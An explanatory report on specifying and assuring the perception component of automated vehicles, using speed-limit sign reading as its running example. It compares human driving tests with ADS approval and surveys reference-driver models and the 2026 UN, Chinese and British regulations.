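# Judging automated vehicles against human drivers, and defining a safety requirement for perception

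## What perception does in an automated vehicle and how safety is argued

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human watching the road. Its perception component turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including signs, vehicles, people and where they are. The rest of the system uses that description to steer and brake, so an error in it can make the vehicle steer or brake incorrectly.

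A person who wants to drive must pass a short test and an eyesight check, but nobody asks for their error rate. There is no such test for an ADS, so its makers have to specify what the perception component must get right and how often, and then give reasons to believe that it does. Both tasks have proved difficult even for traffic signs, which should be among the easier things to recognise. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals standardised their design across some fifty countries, each sign has one correct reading, and carmakers have sold systems that read speed limits since about 2008.

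### From camera image to a change of speed

A car travelling at 100 km/h on a country road approaches a round 60 km/h speed limit sign that is 60 centimetres across. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) A camera behind the windscreen takes 20 images a second. Each image, together with the perception component's output for it, is one frame.

The component first detects the sign, usually by drawing a box around the region of the image where it appears. A sign of real width W at distance d is f × W / d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 2,000 and the sign is 0.6 metres wide, it spans 10 pixels at 120 metres, 20 pixels at 60 metres and 60 pixels at 20 metres. Classification then gives the boxed region a label, "speed limit 60". At 10 pixels, a 60 and an 80 look much alike. If labels become dependable at 20 pixels, the car is then 60 metres from the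 sign. It covers that distance in a little over two seconds, while the camera records about 43 frames of the sign.

Tracking software matches the box in one image with the box in the next, so that 43 readings become one sign with one label, and the other readings can override a single odd one. How much this helps depends on why readings go wrong, since a passing reflection spoils a frame or two but mud on the sign may spoil all 43. The software also has to work out whether the sign applies to this car, because a small plate underneath may restrict it to lorries, or it may belong to an exit lane. The planning software then lowers the target speed and the car slows down.

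Cameras are rarely used alone. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance and shape of nearby objects. Radar works similarly with radio waves, but it measures directly how fast an object is approaching and works better in rain and fog. Lidar can help confirm that a flat plate on a post stands 40 metres ahead, but neither sensor is much use for reading the number on it. The camera's reading of a speed limit is therefore checked mainly against a digital map of stored limits. The map can also supply the unit when a sign omits it, which matters when a car crosses from Northern Ireland, where limits are in miles per hour, into the Republic of Ireland, where they are in kilometres per hour. But maps go out of date, and temporary signs at roadworks may never be added. If the camera reads 60 and the map has 80, the car follows whichever source its designers chose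 to trust.

### Kinds of error, and two different tasks

A misperception is any output of the perception component that differs from what is there. Reporting nothing where the sign stands is a false negative. Reporting a sign where there is none is a false positive, which might happen when a lorry ahead has a round speed sticker on its rear door. Reporting the wrong label, such as 80 for 60, is a misclassification. Researchers who score each type of sign separately usually count a misclassification twice, as a false negative for 60 and a false positive for 80. These errors are not all equally dangerous on the road, which makes them harder to add up.

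A sign-recognition component's results depend heavily on the task it had to perform. In the simpler task, a researcher supplies an image already cropped to a single sign, and the component picks a label from a fixed list. It cannot miss a sign or report one where none exists, because every image contains a sign that has already been located. In a full scene, a sign 20 pixels wide fills about 400 pixels out of perhaps two million, and the component has to reject nearly everything else. Suppose it examines 10,000 candidate regions in each image, at 20 images a second. Even one false alarm per million regions would produce a non-existent sign every five seconds, before tracking removed any of them.

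A driving system has to perform the full-scene task, because a vehicle in traffic needs the location of each object as well as its class. For this reason, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a study by engineers at the car supplier Bosch, excludes the labelling of whole images from its analysis. A low error rate on cropped signs is therefore evidence about only one step in perception.

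### Who is watching the road, and which road

The same sign reader can be used in a car that assists a human driver or in one that drives itself. The engineering society SAE International sets out the field's standard vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The car may steer, control its speed or do both, but a human watches the road and remains the driver. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the complete driving task, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. The level depends on the role that the design gives the human, not on what the human actually does, so someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver under these definitions.

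If a driver-assistance system shows 80 on the dashboard where the posted limit is 60, an attentive driver can ignore it. With an ADS, there may be nobody to notice the error. An error rate that is a nuisance with driver assistance could therefore be a serious hazard with an ADS, even if the camera and software are identical.

An ADS is designed to drive within an operational design domain (ODD), a specified set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day, such as motorways in dry weather. Abrecht and colleagues describe a vehicle developed for highways, for which mountain roads are out of scope. The ODD limits what perception has to handle, but the car also has to recognise whether it is still inside the ODD.

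That job can go wrong too. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives an example from driver assistance. A feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. The car is on a similar road close to a motorway, and the perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, which is a false positive, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts and lets go of the wheel on a road the feature was not designed for.

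### Checking a component against a specification that nobody can write

Safety engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a part meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was the right one.

The country road shows how the two can come apart. Suppose the specification requires the component to read every unobstructed speed-limit sign at least 20 pixels wide, and tests show that it does. Verification has succeeded. But the sign reaches 20 pixels only when it is 60 metres away. A car that starts to brake there from 100 km/h, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, passes the sign at about 83 km/h. It would have needed about 123 metres to get down to 60. The component does exactly what the specification demands, and the specification is wrong for that road. (In machine learning a "validation set" is something else: a batch of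 examples that developers use to compare and tune models during development.)

Verification requires a specification, which is hard to provide for learned components. A programmer writing the software for an electric window can list what should happen for each position of the switch, but nobody can write the corresponding rule for which patterns of pixels show a 60. Even a colour image of 20 by 20 pixels consists of 1,200 numbers, each from 0 to 255, which allows roughly 10^2,890 different images. So instead of writing a specification, developers collect pictures of signs, have people label them, and use a training procedure to adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs largely match the labels.

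Developers can start with a rough requirement, such as "read every speed-limit sign", and make it more precise. They can specify the distance from which a sign must be read, whether a sign half covered in snow counts, and how to treat the sign at the edge of a town, which in most European countries imposes a speed limit but need not show a number. Engineers sometimes write these details as a contract, in which the component reports the correct label if the lens is clean and the sign is in plain view within a given distance. Each refinement makes the requirement easier to test, but none defines it in terms of pixels, and Abrecht and colleagues argue that none could. People can describe an ODD by its weather, road layout and traffic, but it is practically impossible to list every property that might affect the image.

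Developers can estimate how often the component will err on the road by measuring how often it errs on a sample of test images not used in training. The estimate becomes less reliable the more these images differ from what the car encounters on the road. Rare signs appear in few images, so there is little data for training the network to recognise them or for testing whether it does. The images can also become less representative after the car is sold, as its sensors age and the authorities introduce new sign designs.

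### Making the argument

No set of tests can cover every situation on the road, so manufacturers have to argue from the tests they can run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each has evidence that bears on it directly. For example, the broad claim might be that the ADS is acceptably safe on country roads in daylight. One narrower claim would be that the car keeps to the speed limit. Supporting that would be the claim that the perception component reads speed-limit signs early enough for the car to act on them.

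For that last claim, the makers could offer error rates on recorded drives, but because the recordings are limited, they would need other evidence that the results hold on the road. They might show that small changes to an image do not change its label, that the training pictures cover dusk and low sun, and that a monitor in the car catches disagreements between camera and map. A reader can then challenge a specific step in the argument. They might point out that all the recordings come from one country, or that the map and the camera tend to fail at the same roadworks. An obvious weakness is that the company that wants to sell the car also writes the argument for it, and readers cannot see from the argument that a claim is missing if nobody thought of it.

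The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules nonetheless adopted the first global regulations for ADS on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a framework built around the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which covers the draft texts, explains that they prescribe no fixed test procedures and instead require the manufacturer to demonstrate safety against the standard of a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform in use, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

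Engineers draw the content of the argument from three documents published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers malfunctions in electronics or software, whether caused by random part failures or design mistakes. It requires developers to grade each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and to apply stricter methods to the higher grades. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that occurs without a fault, because of a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. It calls for developers to find the conditions that expose such weaknesses and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards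 to AI components and calls for a project-specific assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI.

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken cable that blanks the camera. Abrecht and colleagues trace a case that falls under ISO 21448 because nothing in the car has broken. Someone has put a patch on or near a stop sign, with a pattern that disrupts neural networks. The network is brittle, meaning that small changes to its input can upset its output, so it misses the sign and the car may drive through the junction. The two standards can also treat the same mistake very differently, as the hands-off feature shows. Abbaspour and colleagues judged that wrongly offering the feature could cause severe injuries, but in a situation that seldom arises and that a driver can normally control. ISO 26262 therefore assigns the mistake no safety grade and requires only ordinary quality management.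 Under ISO 21448, the remaining risk must be assessed, because the mistake could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent it.

These editions are still current, though ISO has marked the AI specification, ISO/PAS 8800, for revision and has begun work on the other two. A twelve-week ballot on a draft part of the next edition of ISO 26262 (functional safety) opened on 14 October 2026, and a study of a working draft for the next edition of ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) began on 3 July. The ballot draft states that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, so it will not specify how well a working sign reader must read signs. ISO 21448 calls for developers to set their own acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800 states that detailed requirements are not possible because AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too fast.

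Developers therefore have to choose the numbers, and they can easily choose badly. Abbaspour and colleagues offer sample requirements, as a proof of concept, for the software that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. One requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving. Another requires a new confidence score at least five times a second. If every score counts as a classification, ten hours at that rate contain 180,000 classifications, so the first limit would allow 1,800 errors while the second limit allows one. A requirement for reading speed-limit signs has to avoid that kind of ambiguity. It also has to justify the number it sets for how many signs the perception component may misread, out of all those the car approaches.

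## Why a driving test can license a person but not a machine

Licensing authorities set no such number for people. Great Britain shows how they manage without one, and its government publishes the requirements in detail.

### What a British learner has to do

The theory test comes first. Candidates have 57 minutes to answer 50 questions, as the government guide *Multiple-choice questions* explains, and then watch video clips and respond when they see a developing hazard. According to *Pass mark and test result*, they need 43 correct answers and 44 of the 75 points for spotting hazards. Someone can therefore pass with seven wrong answers, even if all seven were about road signs.

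The practical test starts with an eyesight check. Candidates read a number plate on a parked vehicle 20 metres away, and those who cannot do it fail at once. Under *Driving eyesight rules*, drivers also need an adequate field of vision and a visual acuity of at least 6/12, which means they can read from 6 metres what a person with standard eyesight can read from 12. The examiner does not measure acuity or field of vision. Drivers have to report their own eye problems, but not colour blindness.

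The drive lasts around 40 minutes and stays off motorways, according to *What happens during the test*. It includes one reversing exercise and about 20 minutes of following traffic signs or a sat nav instead of the examiner's directions. Under changes set out by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) in *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025), one test in seven includes an emergency stop, down from one in three. *Driving test faults and your result* gives the pass mark as no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. A successful candidate can start driving straight away, even on a motorway in heavy rain that same night.

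A forty-minute driving test is too short to measure anyone's error rate. A driver who misreads one sign in fifty has a 36% chance of reading every sign correctly on a route with fifty signs, and so of looking as good as someone who almost never misreads one. Examiners can accept such limited evidence because they already know a great deal about people.

### What the examiner takes for granted

In a driving test, the candidate reads a number plate to show that they can see well enough to drive. The examiner does not check whether they can recognise a cyclist at dusk, because a seventeen-year-old with working eyes has spent years recognising people, animals and vehicles from different angles and in different weather. Reading a number plate is easy for a machine, and police forces and car parks have used software to do it for decades. A car with that software could pass the eyesight check and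 still be unable to recognise a child.

A neural network's abilities are also patchier than a person's. Nobody worries that a learner who has read fifty speed-limit signs correctly will misread the next one because it is faded or has a sticker on it. A network that has read the same fifty may fail on that sign, since changes that people barely notice can make it misread, and its past successes do little to predict where it will fail.

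Examiners also rely on a learner's common sense, because they cannot arrange for a fallen tree or for a police officer to wave traffic through a red light. *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (Saripalli, 2018) raises the cases of a nearby car swerving as if its driver were drunk and another coming the wrong way down the road. A learner may never have encountered either, but has a lifetime of knowledge about drunk people and oncoming objects. On the podcast The Deep View, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings discussed a man juggling in a San Francisco street. She doubted that any car's training data included a juggler, and said that nobody could be sure how the cars would respond.

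A machine can be excellent at one part of driving and lack the ability to do another. Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxis in the United States, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. Yet *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites an insurance-industry study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. A person with so few crashes would almost certainly know to slow down for workers in the road.

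Human drivers also have a reason to stay careful after the test, because they can get hurt in a crash and may face a fine, a ban or prison if they cause one. An examiner can reasonably expect that reason to still apply to someone who has driven carefully for 40 minutes. An ADS has nothing to lose, so the threat of punishment will not make it more careful. It does not need fear to prevent some human lapses, such as texting while driving. But fear also makes people slow down when they are unsure what is ahead, and an ADS does that only if its designers have found a way for it to detect its own uncertainty.

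Governments can punish the company instead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, has investigated vehicles with automated features and overseen their recall (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Fischer (2026) adds in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect. Punishment gives the company a strong motive to fix its cars, but it works more slowly than a fine does on a driver, because the cars keep behaving as before until engineers find and correct the cause.

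An examiner who passes a bad driver puts one bad driver on the road, but approving an ADS puts the same software, with the same flaws, into a whole fleet. Suppose a flaw appears only in a certain layout of roadworks, which a car meets once in 10,000 kilometres. A private motorist with that weakness, driving 12,000 kilometres a year, would meet that layout about once a year. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each covering 200 kilometres a day, would meet it 60 times a day. These figures are illustrative, but the fleet size is realistic. Examiners' mistakes are also spread over many separate decisions, some too strict and some too lenient, while a whole fleet depends on one decision.

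Finally, licensing is based on the assumption that a driver will stay much the same. British car licences normally run until the driver is 70 without a second driving test, because people who can drive usually remain able to. A software update can change the behaviour of every car in a fleet overnight, so a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. Further training adjusts many of a network's parameters at once, so teaching it a new roadworks sign might make it worse at reading an old speed limit.

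### Learners get it wrong too, and machines can take harder tests

A short test is not a very reliable guide to how people will drive either. New drivers crash more than experienced ones, and the British test has tended to avoid some of the roads where young drivers get hurt. Between 2019 and 2023, 48% of fatal or serious-injury crashes involving car drivers aged 17 to 24 happened on rural roads, according to Mansfield 103.2's *Driving test changes announced*, though that figure does not show that rural roads are worse for new drivers than for others. Examiners had trouble reaching such roads because they needed slower streets nearby for the stopping exercises. Fosse 107's *Driving test changes announced* gives this as the agency's reason for cutting the number of stops from four to three. It also reports renewed calls for graduated licences, which would restrict activities such as motorway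 driving and carrying a full car of passengers until a driver has more experience.

So a good deal of learning happens after the test, on public roads, where it puts other people at risk. Society accepts this from teenagers, so it is fair to ask why it should not accept it from a machine, particularly one that might soon drive better than they do. The best answer is the size of the fleet. A new driver's weaknesses affect one car and usually shrink with practice, while a fleet can repeat a mistake dozens of times before anyone fixes it. However, a software correction can also go to every car, whereas other learners gain nothing from one learner's near miss.

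Developers can also test a machine in ways that an examiner cannot test a person. They can run a perception component on millions of recorded scenes overnight. They can replay the exact images in which it misread a road sign, change only the brightness, and see whether it still fails. An examiner cannot recreate the same moment at a junction, and the learner would remember the first attempt. Before releasing an update, developers can run the whole collection again and check whether the new version misreads any signs that the old one read correctly.

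Replaying a recording works well for testing how software reads signs, since the sign looks the same whatever label the software gives it. It works less well for driving. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the recorded images no longer match what the car would have seen, and developers need a simulator to generate new ones. Simulated images may differ from real ones in ways that affect a network but seem unimportant to the people checking them. A collection of scenes, however large, also contains only what someone recorded or thought to create. Testing on such a collection greatly weakens the objection about overnight updates but does much less to address the problem of the juggler.

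### Proposals to test the car's sight or its driving

Several researchers have nonetheless argued that automated vehicles should take some kind of test. In 2018 Cummings, a former Navy pilot who then ran a robotics laboratory at Duke University, called for driverless cars to pass a vision test. Offline Report's *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018), a blog post about a radio interview, describes the proposal and notes that California tests the eyesight of human drivers but not the software that combines a car's sensor readings. That April, Cummings had told congressional staff that regulation should keep up with the speed of development, according to Duke Today's *Technological, Regulatory Innovation Needed to Ensure Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Research* (2018).

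One advantage of a vision test over a test drive is that it examines perception separately. On the road, a car that misreads a 60 sign as 80 may still drive at 60 because its map has the right limit, and the examiner would never know about the error. But a useful vision test would have to cover recognition as well as sharpness. Someone would have to decide which signs, people and vehicles to show the car, in what light, and what should partly block the view. Making those decisions is close to writing a specification for perception, which nobody has managed to do.

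Other proposals concern driving as a whole. Fortune's *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test* (2024) reported that Henry Liu of the University of Michigan called for a national driver's test that self-driving vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. Liu runs Mcity, a mock town where companies and the government test such vehicles. According to Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, his main reason is that American regulation is reactive and leaves companies to regulate themselves. NHTSA had issued only voluntary guidelines, which didn't include a driving test, and Liu thought that even a voluntary test might help. Saripalli, who develops automated shuttles, also wanted a driving test but acknowledged that no test track is like the country's actual roads.

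It is unclear who would run such a test in the United States. States license drivers and the federal government regulates vehicles, but a self-driving car is both, as Saripalli pointed out. Fischer reports that the national strategy of September 2026 leaves this division of authority unchanged. Federal officials have instead started work on a vehicle standard that resembles a driving test.

### The American attempt to write a test

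In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked for comments on how to define and assess the safety of an ADS objectively, but no performance standard followed. The agency now plans to identify "behavioral competencies" that an ADS must have, and tests for each that are objective, practicable and repeatable. The law firm Sidley notes that the plan also includes measures for predicting and tracking safety outcomes. Claims Journal reported in July that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements.

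Unlike the United Nations rules, this plan relies on fixed tests. A manufacturer has less room to argue its way through a fixed test than through a safety case, but it can prepare for the test more easily. British examiners don't publish their driving test routes, so that candidates cannot practise them. A manufacturer, however, can be certain of passing only if it knows the test in advance, and developers who know the test can train their software on the same situations. A car might then handle the roadworks in the test perfectly and real ones badly. Varying the layout between tests would reduce this problem, but manufacturers would be less certain of passing.

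Tsipursky argues that the tests must include exceptional situations. Manufacturers would list conditions in which the ordinary rules conflict with, say, a police officer's directions, and then demonstrate what the vehicle does, including when its confidence drops. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA pressed developers about one such situation, driverless cars that get in the way of emergency crews. A bill in Congress would give the agency two years to set minimum standards for how the cars must support those crews, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Testing what happens when confidence drops is a good idea, but it would not catch every perception error, because a network can misread a 60 sign as 80 with high confidence, and the car would then not switch to its fallback behavior.

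None of this is yet a requirement. On 26 June NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a separate programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up work on the standards (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The national strategy followed on 3 September, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026) promised the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles. Fischer points out that the strategy is not binding and that NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes a rule.

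The agency had planned to publish that notice in October. On 2 November Tsipursky still described the standards as under development. Officials hope to finish them before the presidential term ends in January 2029. That is ambitious, because a three-year consortium that began in mid-2026 would end about six months after that.

### What a test drive can establish

A test drive is more useful for rejecting a machine than for approving one. If the car on the country road misses a clean 60 sign in daylight, nobody needs statistics to see that something is wrong. A drive can also reveal a badly aimed camera, and repeating the same route after an update can show that the car has lost an ability.

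If the car reads every sign on the test, the examiner has learned that this version of the software can read those signs in that day's light. The same performance by a human candidate would be decent evidence that they can read the signs in the next town, but for a machine the examiner also needs evidence that the route resembles the rest of the ODD in the ways that affect the network. Even then, the test is too short to distinguish a car that misreads one sign in a thousand from one that misreads one in a million.

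## Which human driver is the yardstick

Regulators in many countries now want an ADS to drive at least as well as a person, so they have to decide which human driver to compare it with. Engineers call this the reference driver, who may be real or idealised. The choice affects the requirements for perception, because an ADS that has to match a very good driver must detect more things, and detect them earlier.

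### Five candidates and a child between parked cars

The least demanding yardstick is the average crash rate across all driving, including by people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a message. It doesn't describe an individual driver. A stricter yardstick is the attentive, unimpaired driver, who watches the road and reacts promptly but may still drive too fast for the street. The careful and competent driver, a standard from British traffic law, also slows down before anything has gone wrong. An expert, such as a driving examiner, does the same with more skill.

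A regulator can also leave out the comparison with human drivers and require that the ADS pose no unreasonable risk. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles does this by requiring manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to the people in the vehicle and to other road users.

Suppose an ADS is driving at 50 km/h, the legal limit, along a street lined with parked cars. A child steps out from between two of them, 20 metres ahead. The ADS starts to brake half a second later and hits the child at 27 km/h. The table compares the ADS with four human drivers who have identical brakes. The 1.15-second reaction time and the braking come from a driver model in a United Nations regulation. The speeds and the other reaction times are illustrative.

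| Driver | Speed | Time before braking starts | Distance needed to stop | Child 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 24 m | Hit at 27 km/h |
| Distracted | 50 km/h | 2.5 s | 51 m | Hit at 50 km/h |
| Attentive | 50 km/h | 1.15 s | 33 m | Hit at 48 km/h |
| Careful and competent | 30 km/h | 1.15 s | 17 m | Stops in time |
| Expert, foot over the brake | 30 km/h | 0.75 s | 13 m | Stops in time |

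The ADS did well compared with the attentive driver, because although both hit the child, the ADS was going much more slowly at impact. It failed compared with the careful and competent driver, who would have slowed down beside the parked cars and stopped with three metres to spare. The expert is a stricter standard still, but the difference appears only when the child is closer. At 15 metres, the careful driver would hit the child at about 17 km/h, while the expert would stop in time.

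The average of all driving is a rate, so it can't be used to judge a single crash. Imagine that of every 100 people who drive down this street, 30 slow to 30 km/h, 60 drive attentively at 50 km/h and 10 are distracted. If the child stepped out in front of each of them, 70 would hit the child, nearly all at close to full speed. A fleet of these ADS vehicles would hit the child every time, but at 27 km/h. The fleet is worse than average if the regulator counts collisions, and probably better if it counts deaths.

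Under the standard that doesn't refer to a human driver, a manufacturer fails if it could reasonably have made the crash less likely. Driving at 50 km/h past parked cars would probably fail. This standard can also be stricter than any human comparison. If a roof sensor could have detected the child over the bonnet of the parked car, and the manufacturer ignored the sensor's data, it could not defend itself by showing that an expert driver at street level couldn't have seen the child.

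These standards place different requirements on the perception component. To react as fast as the attentive driver, it must find the child within 1.15 seconds, or 23 frames at 20 frames a second. To match the careful driver, it must also recognise the parked cars as a place where a child might appear, before there is a child to detect. A test that begins when the child steps out would not measure that second ability. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed the requirement in draft European rules for vehicles to anticipate hazards, but similarly objected that the assessment did not explicitly cover it.

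### How a reference driver becomes a calculation

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within one lane. Guidance annexed to the regulation describes a model of a competent and careful driver, which testers can use to decide which crashes the system should have avoided. According to the text carried by MarkLines, the regulation applies on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and its original version limited speed to 60 km/h. Later amendments allow up to 130 km/h.

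The main scenario is a car cutting in from the next lane. The model driver notices once the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge that there is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or 7.59 metres per second squared, on a dry road. The model driver never steers.

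Applied to the attentive driver in the street, at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the calculation has three steps:

- Before braking starts, the car covers 13.9 × 1.15 = 16.0 metres.
- While the braking builds up, it covers 13.9 × 0.6 − 7.59 × 0.6² / 6 = 7.9 metres and slows to 11.6 metres per second.
- At full braking, it covers a further 11.6² / (2 × 7.59) = 8.9 metres.

The total is about 33 metres. The regulation's guidance does not apply these figures to children on city streets, where a driver might take longer to react, but the method is the same. Testers simulate a cut-in at many speeds and distances. They expect the automated system to avoid every crash that the model driver avoids, and they treat any other crash as one that a careful human could not have prevented.

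The model driver turns a vague phrase into something an engineer can test, and it limits how long perception may take. The model has a reaction time but no error rate. The driver always notices the other car, never mistakes a lorry for a bridge, and never sees a car that isn't there. The model therefore gives developers no figure for how often the perception component may miss a vehicle.

Waymo's reference driver is a model called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). A conflict is a situation that will end in a crash unless someone reacts. The model's reaction time varies with the situation, an approach that Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo set out in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (2022). They studied recordings of human drivers in crashes and near-crashes, and marked when the first evidence of trouble appeared and when it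 became unmistakable. The longer the gap between those two moments, the longer people took to respond. The model therefore reacts faster to a child who darts into the road than to a car ahead that slows down gradually.

That is more realistic than a single figure for every situation, but it takes more judgement to apply, because someone has to decide when the evidence began. In a related 2022 study, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona and found that the NIEON driver would have prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's own system 75%. The comparison is demanding, since real drivers look away, but Waymo designed and carried it out for its own product.

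An undistracted driver is not necessarily a careful one. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on Britain's draft safety principles, mentions an operator that uses an ideal driver of this kind and suggests that such a driver may count as careful and competent "under some definitions". In the street with the parked cars, though, the attentive driver and the careful driver react equally fast, but the careful driver had already slowed to 30 km/h. A model of how people respond to a conflict does not cover how fast they should have been driving before it.

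### What the UN, China and Britain have written down

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for ADS as two texts under different treaties. Document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 is a Global Technical Regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), now numbered GTR 26, and document 2026/137 is UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that Regulation 185 binds places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves a vehicle before it goes on sale. GTR 26 is for countries including the United States, China and Canada, and takes effect in each only when that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds that a country that decides it cannot do so must tell the forum why in writing.

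Regulation 185 is not yet in force. United Nations (2026), a treaty notice dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027.

The two texts differ slightly in how they compare an ADS with a competent and careful driver. The January draft of Regulation 26 required an ADS to perform "at least to the level" of that driver. Regulation 185, as quoted by the Department for Transport, calls for a level of safety at least equivalent to that driver's "as a general concept". The draft also required the ADS to be free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Under both of the draft's conditions, an ADS could perform better than the human driver and still fail if it posed a risk that its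 manufacturer could reasonably have removed.

Carmakers objected to the human comparison. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their trade association in the United States, told NHTSA that the draft did not define the baseline or explain how manufacturers would show they had matched it. It noted that researchers are still working out how to measure a human benchmark, and asked for objective measures tied to particular scenarios. The association also objected to a flat rule that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause collisions", since sensors can be blocked and cars need distance to stop.

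A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers choose their method as long as they explain it. They may use a reference driver, like the model in Regulation 157, or list what a careful driver does and show that the ADS does those things, or combine the two. The proposal does not presume that one approach is better than another. That is sensible while the research is unsettled, but it allows two companies to meet the same rule by comparing their cars with different drivers.

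National authorities also interpret "careful and competent driver" differently. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining such a driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That would be close to an expert standard, whereas Britain's testing agency has adapted the framework its examiners use for learners, who can pass at a much lower standard.

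*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that a UN working party adopted the guidance in September 2026 and that a revised draft followed in November. The guidance is not binding. The November draft would expressly allow an ADS to combine sensor data with other information, such as map data. That would seem to let a stored speed limit of 60 make up for a sign that the camera had misread on the country road.

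China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 but not automated parking, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, an English summary for European companies, gives the benchmark as a "competent, attentive human driver" and adds that the vehicle must pose no unreasonable risk to other road users. An attentive driver could be a less demanding benchmark than a careful one, although the difference may come only from the translation. China's industry plan for 2026 to 2030 goes further than the standard and aims for automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers.

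In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The June 2026 draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" such drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September.

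The draft's ten principles mostly describe how vehicles should behave, such as obeying traffic law and signs, detecting and responding to hazards, and adapting to the weather. The tenth defines the reference driver most closely. If a company uses data about human drivers to show that its vehicle is safe, the data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A company therefore could not simply compare its vehicles with the average of all traffic, or with drivers in Arizona.

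As far as their published descriptions show, none of the three sets a numerical requirement for perception. Sandhu and colleagues note that the UN rules prescribe no fixed performance metrics. SESEC mentions in the Chinese standard requirements for specific scenarios and confirmatory tests by a third party, but no permitted rate of missed or misread objects. The British draft sets no figures for safety, and the Department for Transport explains why.

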